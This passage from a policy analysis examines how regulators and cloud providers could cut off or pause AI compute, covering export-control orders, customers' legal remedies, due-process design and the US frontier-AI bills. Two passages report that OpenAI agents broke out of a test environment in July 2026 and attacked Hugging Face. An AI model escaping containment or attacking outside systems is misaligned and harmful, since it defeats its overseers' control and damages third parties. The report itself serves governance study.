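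Short orders often escape review in this way. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over defense export licenses after the government agreed to process the company's applications, and left the wider legal question unanswered. Courts can make an exception when a dispute ends too quickly for them to decide it and is likely to happen again to the same company. Legion might have qualified, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But a small company that has its tools back has little reason to spend money on setting a legal precedent for others.

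### How an order on compute would differ

An order to cut off computing power would probably have a stronger legal basis than the order to Anthropic, at least for new equipment. A chip shipped to Malaysia is clearly an export, but a Canadian's conversation with a model on an American server may not be. Chips are also easier to control. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as equipment with serial numbers that inspectors can track.

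A cloud provider should find it easier than Anthropic did to cut off only the right customer. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and did not know their nationalities. A data center outside the United States will have relatively few customers that rent 758 or more H100s, and the remote access rule already pushes it to learn who owns those customers. Customer checks can therefore protect innocent customers, because a supplier that knows who its customers are has less reason to cut off all of them. The June outage resembled de-risking by banks, which drop whole groups of customers because investigating each one costs too much, except that Anthropic lacked the information to tell its users apart.

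A mistaken order on compute would be much harder to reverse than one on a model. Anthropic could restore everyone's access to Fable 5 in a day, because one customer's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. If a provider takes 1,000 H100s from one customer, it can rent them to another within hours. If BIS later admits its mistake, the first customer may have to wait months for replacements. If the provider has also deleted the customer's data, weeks of training may be lost.

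### Suing the supplier

A customer can sue its supplier for breach of contract. Parler sued Amazon on January 11, 2021, the day after its social network went offline. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach before Amazon could end the service. It also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter to remove a competitor.

On January 21 Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's service. The 30-day period applied to only one way of ending the contract. Another clause let Amazon end it immediately if it had grounds for a suspension, and Parler had not denied that some of its content broke Amazon's rules. Parler had also conceded that money could make up for much of its loss, which weakened its case for an emergency order. It dropped the federal suit in March and sued for damages in a Washington state court, but does not appear to have won any.

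A customer has an even weaker claim when the supplier cuts it off because of a government order. Supply contracts, including Amazon's standard terms, commonly excuse failures to perform caused by such an order. Amazon's terms also rule out compensation for lost profits and limit its liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A large developer could negotiate for advance notice, a copy of its data and a refund, but a company of Legion's size usually has to accept the standard terms.

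The customer could instead ask the government for compensation, but a 1923 Supreme Court decision weakens its claim. During the First World War, a company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918 and told it not to fill Omnia's order. The Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because the government had taken only the steel, for which it paid the steelmaker, and had merely prevented Omnia's contract from being carried out. A cloud customer whose provider must obey an export order is in much the same position.

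### Getting off a government list

A customer on the Entity List knows that the government has acted against it, unlike one that loses service because of a confidential letter. It can request removal in writing. The request goes to a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company to the list, but removal must be unanimous, so any one department can block it. BIS's rules set a 30-day target for the vote, but the committee can first request more information. The company can't appeal a refusal through BIS's ordinary procedure.

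Requests for removal sometimes succeed when the company changes its business. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, in February 2024 because governments had used its products for censorship and surveillance. Sandvine left dozens of non-democratic countries, changed its management and promised part of its profits to groups that protect internet freedom. BIS removed it in October 2024. This route offers little to a company that did nothing wrong and so has nothing to change.

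A company on a US sanctions list can also ask the Treasury to reconsider, submit evidence and propose changes, but the Treasury has no fixed deadline. It sanctioned the Russian aluminum producer Rusal in April 2018 and removed it from the list in January 2019, after the oligarch Oleg Deripaska had reduced his control of the company. Meanwhile, the Treasury repeatedly extended licenses that let Rusal's customers and suppliers wind down their dealings with it. Unlike Lutnick's order, those licenses protected businesses that nobody had accused of anything.

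Courts can be faster if they are allowed to examine the evidence. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department had relied partly on an award the Chinese government gave Xiaomi's founder. A federal judge found the evidence too weak and suspended the listing in March, and the department agreed in May to remove the company. Xiaomi could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which is mostly unavailable to companies on the Entity List.

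In the EU, a sanctioned company can ask the General Court to annul its listing. If the company challenges the reasons for the listing, the authorities must support them with evidence. But the case can take years, and the authorities can list the company again on better grounds. Nayara, an Indian refiner, got its Microsoft services back much sooner, while it was still on the list.

None of these procedures fits a customer that isn't on a list. BIS has a general appeal for people "directly and adversely affected" by its administrative actions. A customer could try to use this to challenge an is-informed letter, but it would have to file within 45 days of the date on a notice it may never have seen. A customer has even less to appeal when a supplier drops it voluntarily. When Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, for example, the US government had not yet listed Megaspeed.

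### Complaint rights under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives customers some rights against the supplier itself. It distinguishes a hosting service, which stores information for its customers, from an online platform, which also spreads that information to the public. Cloud computing generally counts as hosting. Under the Act's recitals, a cloud provider does not become a platform just because a social network runs on its servers.

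| Duty | Article | Cloud host | Online platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| State its rules clearly and apply them objectively and proportionately | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Give specific reasons for a suspension | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Handle complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision | 20 | No | Yes, unless it is small |
| Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | 21 | No | Yes, unless it is small |

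Under Article 17, a cloud provider that closes an account must explain the facts, the law or contract term it relied on, and how the customer can seek redress. It only has to do this by the time the suspension begins, so the customer may get no advance warning. If Amazon had cut off a European equivalent of Parler in 2026, it would have had to explain its decision but not to consider a complaint.

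Article 17 applies only when the provider objects that information the customer supplied is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. It probably would not cover a customer that lost access to chips because of its ownership. Article 9 comes closer to solving the problem of secret orders. When an authority orders a provider to act against illegal content, the provider must tell the affected customer about the order, the reasons for it and how to contest it. The authority can delay that notice, for instance to protect an investigation. Lawmakers could apply the same duty to orders about compute.

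The complaint rights that cloud customers lack seem worth having. European Commission figures for the first half of 2025 show that the out-of-court bodies overturned about half of the platforms' decisions in the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People tend to pursue only their stronger complaints, so the platforms' overall error rate must be much lower. The bodies' rulings are not binding. But a cloud provider would have far fewer suspensions to explain than Facebook, and each would matter more to the customer.

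### What a fair process would include

A customer first needs notice. Except in an emergency, the regulator could give the supplier and the customer ten days to respond before an order takes effect. In a June 2026 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Nobody seems to have asked the same on behalf of Anthropic's customers.

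The notice should give reasons specific enough for the customer to answer. A customer told "Our records show that a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of you" can respond with its share register, but it can't dispute a notice that says only "national security". If the evidence is secret, the regulator can give the customer a summary and show the rest to a judge.

Someone outside the agency's enforcement staff should then check the basic facts within days. US aviation law offers a precedent. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is really an emergency. The Board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. For compute, a first review could cover only who the customer is, who owns it and how many chips it uses,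 because officials can establish those facts quickly.

The regulator should also restore whatever is clearly safe while it investigates the rest. Lutnick did this with Mythos 5 after two weeks, though he could change the approved list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An order on compute could let a customer download its data or keep a service running for hospitals, while removing the customer's capacity to train new models. The regulator should say from the start what would end the order. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 40 sets of AI rules and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained when a stopped system could resume.

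Compensation is the hardest part to design. If the government had to pay all of a customer's lost profits, officials might hesitate to act against a real danger, and customers would exaggerate their losses. A narrower rule could make the government pay only for keeping the customer's chips and data in reserve during the cutoff, and only if the order turns out to be wrong. At $2.50 per chip per hour, holding 1,000 H100s for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 outage, would cost $1.14 million. The customer would keep its place in the queue for chips, though it would still lose business.

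Suppliers need protection from lawsuits when they obey an order in good faith. The US Defense Production Act already protects companies from liability for following orders made under it, but the main export control statute does not appear to have an equivalent. The protection should have limits, because otherwise a supplier could use a narrow order as an excuse to drop unwanted customers. Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't identify them, which seems excusable for a few days, but a cloud provider that already knew who owned each customer would not have that excuse.

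### When there is no time for notice

Some dangers are too urgent for a regulator to give ten days' warning. A customer that learns of an investigation can copy its model to another country. The danger may also come from the AI system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A regulator facing an attack like that should be able to order the computers stopped first and give its reasons afterwards.

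Failing to stop a dangerous system may also be a more common mistake than stopping one too soon. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. The sample overstates the problem, since incidents that somebody stopped early enough would not appear in it. The finding is still useful to compare with the June case, where the complaint was that the government acted too quickly.

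An emergency order should end automatically unless the regulator can justify extending it. Suppose acting at once would prevent $10 million of damage if the danger is real, and a wrongly accused customer loses $50,000 a day. Acting without notice is worthwhile when

q × H > (1 − q) × c × t

where q is the chance that the danger is real, H is the damage prevented, c is the customer's daily loss and t is the number of days before someone corrects a mistaken order. If a mistaken order lasts a year, the regulator needs to be about 65% sure. If it expires after 14 days, 7% is enough. Automatic expiry therefore lets a regulator act on much weaker evidence, as long as it can confirm a real danger before the time runs out.

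US federal courts use the same limit. A judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days and the judge can extend it only briefly. BIS's temporary denial orders last up to 180 days, which is far too long for a company that rents all its computing power. Under a 14-day limit, Lutnick's order to Anthropic would have needed a new justification on June 26, the day he first relaxed it.

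An order that expires protects customers only if it is difficult to renew. BIS has repeatedly renewed its 2022 temporary denial order against the Russian airline Aeroflot, with good reason in that case. For compute, an independent judge could approve each renewal and require new evidence. While an order is in force, the provider should pause the customer's work without deleting anything. A paused training run can't do damage, and the customer can resume from its last saved copy if the regulator was wrong.

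## How well would these tools work for rules on frontier AI?

Suppliers could help enforce safety rules on frontier AI mainly by telling a regulator who is training large models and by stopping a training run when its developer won't. The main federal proposals seem to put the duties on developers and give suppliers neither task. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, came closest to giving suppliers a role.

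### What California asked of computing clusters

The California bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of its duties applied to developers, but some applied to operators of large computing clusters. According to the California Legislature's digest of a late version, an operator needed written procedures for any customer that used enough computing power to train such a model, and had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train one.

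The operator had to verify the customer's identity, record the internet addresses the customer used to access the cluster, and keep its records for at least seven years, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The operator also had to be able to shut down whatever the customer was training or running. The state's attorney general was in charge of enforcement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

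In Heim and colleagues' terms, the bill made the operator a record keeper and gave it the means to be an enforcer. It required the operator to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify when the operator had to do so. The attorney general would presumably have needed a court order to stop a particular run.

The penalties for developers were fairly large. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a first violation could cost up to 10% of the value of the computing power used to train the model, and later ones up to 30%. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $174 million at the rental price and efficiency assumed earlier, so the maximum fines would be about $17 million and $52 million. Cluster operators faced much lower fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. An operator would therefore have saved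 money by skipping a $100,000 investigation of a customer, even if it was certain to pay the full fine for a first violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, regulates frontier developers but leaves out the cluster duties.

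Newsom has since moved towards stronger controls. In November 2026 he published recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The duties to test models and prepare for a shutdown would again fall on AI companies.

### The bills before Congress

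*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals for regulating frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None was law in early December.

They consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could also limit how fast a company's models improved or the "inputs" to developing them, which presumably include computing power. A cap on computing power would be hard to enforce using only the developer's own figures, and a cloud provider's billing records would be an obvious second source.

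The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

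Hashim and colleagues mention no duties on chip sellers or cloud providers in their short summary of the three proposals. They may have left out a minor duty, but none of the 22 definitions in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is of a cloud provider or a data center.

The bills' sponsors have publicized the powers to stop a model in more detail than the penalties. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the company would face civil or criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties, emergency powers and due process, but their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of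 Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not specify penalty amounts or a court.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Developers would probably have better rights of appeal under these bills than suppliers have against BIS. The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to publish draft rules and take comments, which BIS is largely exempt from doing. Courts could also review the regulator's orders in the ordinary way, unless Congress excluded that as it did for BIS. Anthropic's draft bill would go further by requiring the Commerce Department to get approval from a federal court in Washington before halting a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its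 own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### Stopping a training run

Suppose a US developer rents 50,000 H100s in Virginia to train a model using 10^26 operations. At 40% efficiency, the run would take 58 days. On day 30, the Commerce Department concludes that the model could help people make biological weapons and orders the developer to stop, but the developer continues the run.

| Step | Developer | Cloud provider |
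|---|---|---|
| Receives an order to stop | Proposed law (FRONTIER and SAFE) | Absent |
| Someone notices that the run continues | Proposed law (SAFE's evaluators) | Absent: the provider has useful data but no duty to check it |
| Must stop within a set time | Proposed law, with the deadline presumably set in the order | Absent |
| Pays a penalty for delay | Proposed law (civil or criminal) | Absent |
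| Can appeal | Existing law (court review of agency orders) | No order to appeal |

The department has no clear power to give this order today. Congress has not created a federal procedure for stopping AI systems, as Perez notes. A June 2026 executive order on AI security set up voluntary testing and explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Export law applied to Anthropic's models that month because foreigners were using them, but an American company training a model in Virginia is not exporting anything. BIS could still disrupt the training run by barring the developer's foreign employees from working on it.

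The EU is somewhat better prepared. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer for refusing. But that power mainly covers models already on the market.

The cloud provider could probably see from its usage data that the run was continuing. But nobody is required to tell the provider about the order, and the provider isn't required to check. If a Chinese company had rented the same chips in Malaysia, BIS could have required a license and penalized a supplier that ignored the warning signs.

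A long procedure would give the developer more time to finish the training run. Anthropic's draft bill gives independent evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. If the evaluators took the full 72 hours and a judge then took ten days, the run would be 74% complete when the order arrived. That delay may be acceptable for the sake of an independent check, since a partly trained model that nobody uses does little harm. The case is more urgent if the developer is already using early versions to write code or run experiments.

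Even the AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day might not deter the developer. The Act would probably not cover this run, because it applies to systems that a company already offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. If it did, the fines over the remaining 28 days would total $560 million, while the large developer in the earlier example would lose $2 billion by postponing a release for three months. The developer would therefore do better to finish the run and pay. To prevent this, the regulator would also need the power to ban the finished model, or prosecutors would have to charge the executives.

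The same penalty should easily persuade the cloud provider to stop the run. The provider earns about $3 million a day from the rental, so stopping would cost it at most $84 million in rent, compared with $560 million in penalties for continuing. This is probably the best argument for including suppliers in a safety law, because the provider gains only rent from the run, while the developer gains a new model. The argument is weaker if the provider owns part of the developer, as Amazon does with Anthropic, or fears losing later contracts. A direct order would at least protect the provider from being accused of choosing to abandon its customer.

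A sensible law would send the order to both the developer and the provider, and give the provider a few hours to pause the work. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, and a provider that controls the machines should not need longer. The order would also have to bind any other provider that learned of it, because the developer could otherwise resume the work elsewhere from its last saved copy. Perez, who proposes emergency powers over computing infrastructure, warns that stopping an AI system in one place may leave it running in another.

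### Which models does a compute threshold miss?

All of this assumes that the law covers the model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the safety frameworks it requires would not have to cover most of those models, even if Anthropic was subject to the Act.

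Under that version, the regulator could only raise the threshold. It would have to consider improvements in efficiency, which is odd because better efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 could be matched with about 10^25 in 2028, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover the newer model. The sponsors may have worried more that a regulator would extend the law to small companies. That concern is reasonable, but the Act's revenue and spending tests already protect small companies from the main duties.

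For a supplier, total operations is also an awkward measure. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented on the day the contract starts, but it learns the total only as the run goes on. BIS avoids this problem by measuring the chips' capacity. Its limit of 758 H100s is far too low to single out frontier training, however, as the table shows. (It assumes 40% efficiency and one megawatt per thousand H100s.)

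| Operations to train the model | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Power needed | Time needed with 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 megawatts | 1 year |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 10 years |

A safety law could use both measures by requiring providers to identify any customer that rents 3,000 H100s or more, then count the chip-hours. Egan and Heim proposed a version in which providers would set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold without reading the customer's data or code, as Ansari describes in his hardware study.

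Counting fails if the customer spreads the run over several providers. Four providers that each rented out 8,000 H100s would each measure about a quarter of a 10^26 run, and none would have anything to report. Splitting the run slows it down, because distant sites have to keep exchanging data, but the slowdown seems to be shrinking. The simplest remedy is for every provider to report its large customers to one government office, which can add up the totals. The office would still need other countries' figures if some providers were abroad.

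Providers could also try to recognize training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But if a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time about both groups would flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs, so half of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers trying to disguise their work. They seem good enough to justify questioning customers but not cutting off their service.

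### Running models and open weights

A rule about training would also not have covered the most serious incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack either, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that this one began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

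*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds in EU and US rules put no obligation on running a model. But a developer can partly replace training with computing power used later, for example by letting a model try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In Ansari's example, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24. A training run of that size would take about 320 H100s for 90 days, fewer than half the number that triggers a BIS license.

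Cloud providers are less well placed to supervise running models than training. A frontier training run is one large job for one identifiable customer, whereas a model in use may answer millions of short requests from people the provider has never dealt with. Many of those people are individuals, so reading their requests would also raise the privacy objections that seemed weak for training. But providers can see how many chips a customer uses. Running thousands of agents at once takes a lot of chips, and a provider could report that usage without knowing what the agents are doing.

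Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, reduce suppliers' leverage further. A supplier can help enforce rules while the developer trains such a model, but once the weights are published, people can run copies on their own machines or any cloud, and no supplier can recall them. Ansari cites arguments that efficient open-weight models make controls on a few large cloud companies partly obsolete. The controls do seem to keep some value, because running a large model for many users still takes many chips, although a single harmful use may not.

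### What the feasibility studies found

Three 2026 studies examined whether the technical tools exist. They mostly agree that cloud providers can do useful things now and that controls built into chips are years away.

In his hardware study, Ansari rates providers' billing and usage records as ready to use and customer checks as nearly ready, while on-chip meters that count operations still need research. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its activity, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a customer who wants to cheat. He recommends using them first where providers cooperate. He does not think governance hardware has to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering.

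In his study of running models, he is more optimistic about existing technology. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms rely on technology that large providers already use commercially, but none works adequately against a government that runs the model itself and wants to evade the rules. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

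Koopmanschap and Barten asked how well international controls would work as dangerous models came to need less computing power. They divided the problem into supervising known data centers, keeping new chips from escaping supervision, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The table above shows why. The 32,000 H100s needed to reach 10^26 in 90 days draw about 32 megawatts, which a satellite should detect, while the 3,200 needed for 10^25 draw about 3 megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably.

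They are more confident about the other two tasks, because so few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could cut the power to a known building. But they considered only technical feasibility and assumed constant supervision by inspectors and cameras. No government has yet agreed to anything like that. For US safety law, their result suggests that it is worth recording who receives new chips now, since finding the chips later will be harder.

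### Regulate the developer or the supplier?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on frontier AI should focus on large developers as entities, whatever the size of a particular model. An AI system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, so a definition based on training can quickly go out of date. They point out that US law already regulates banks and insurers as entities because risky financial products also change quickly.

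Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar approach in November 2026. The law he outlined would require developers to assess risks before training and accept evaluators with "employee-like access", and might also make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei has an interest in how these rules are designed, but they would burden his own company.

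This approach handles several of the earlier problems well. A regulator with authority over the whole company can examine a model trained with 10^25 operations, a fleet of agents or an internal test. It can also ask how the developer tested a model and regulate companies, such as Google, that own their data centers.

Supporters of supplier duties, such as Heim and colleagues, can fairly argue that these duties would make developers' claims easier to verify. Ansari's hardware study found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none had set up an independent technical check. Suppliers' records could provide one at little cost. They could also support rules based on company size, because a developer with $2 billion of cloud invoices would struggle to claim that it had spent less than the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold.

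Suppliers can also find developers that a regulator doesn't know about. A law for large, established companies could miss a new company with rich investors and no revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would exempt such a company from its main duties until it had earned more than $50 million over three years, however much it spent on training. The company's cloud provider would know about it from the day it started renting computing power.

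The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the debate suggests, provided that the supplier's role stays small. A cloud provider could identify its largest customers, report their computing use to the regulator and pause a run when ordered to. Evaluators who can examine the model should still judge whether it is safe, especially where the provider sells a competing one. Probably fewer than a hundred customers worldwide rent 32,000 H100s or more, so the reports would be easy to review. If the threshold had to fall to 3,200 as training became more efficient, there would be many more customers to check, and a growing share of them would have nothing to do with frontier AI.
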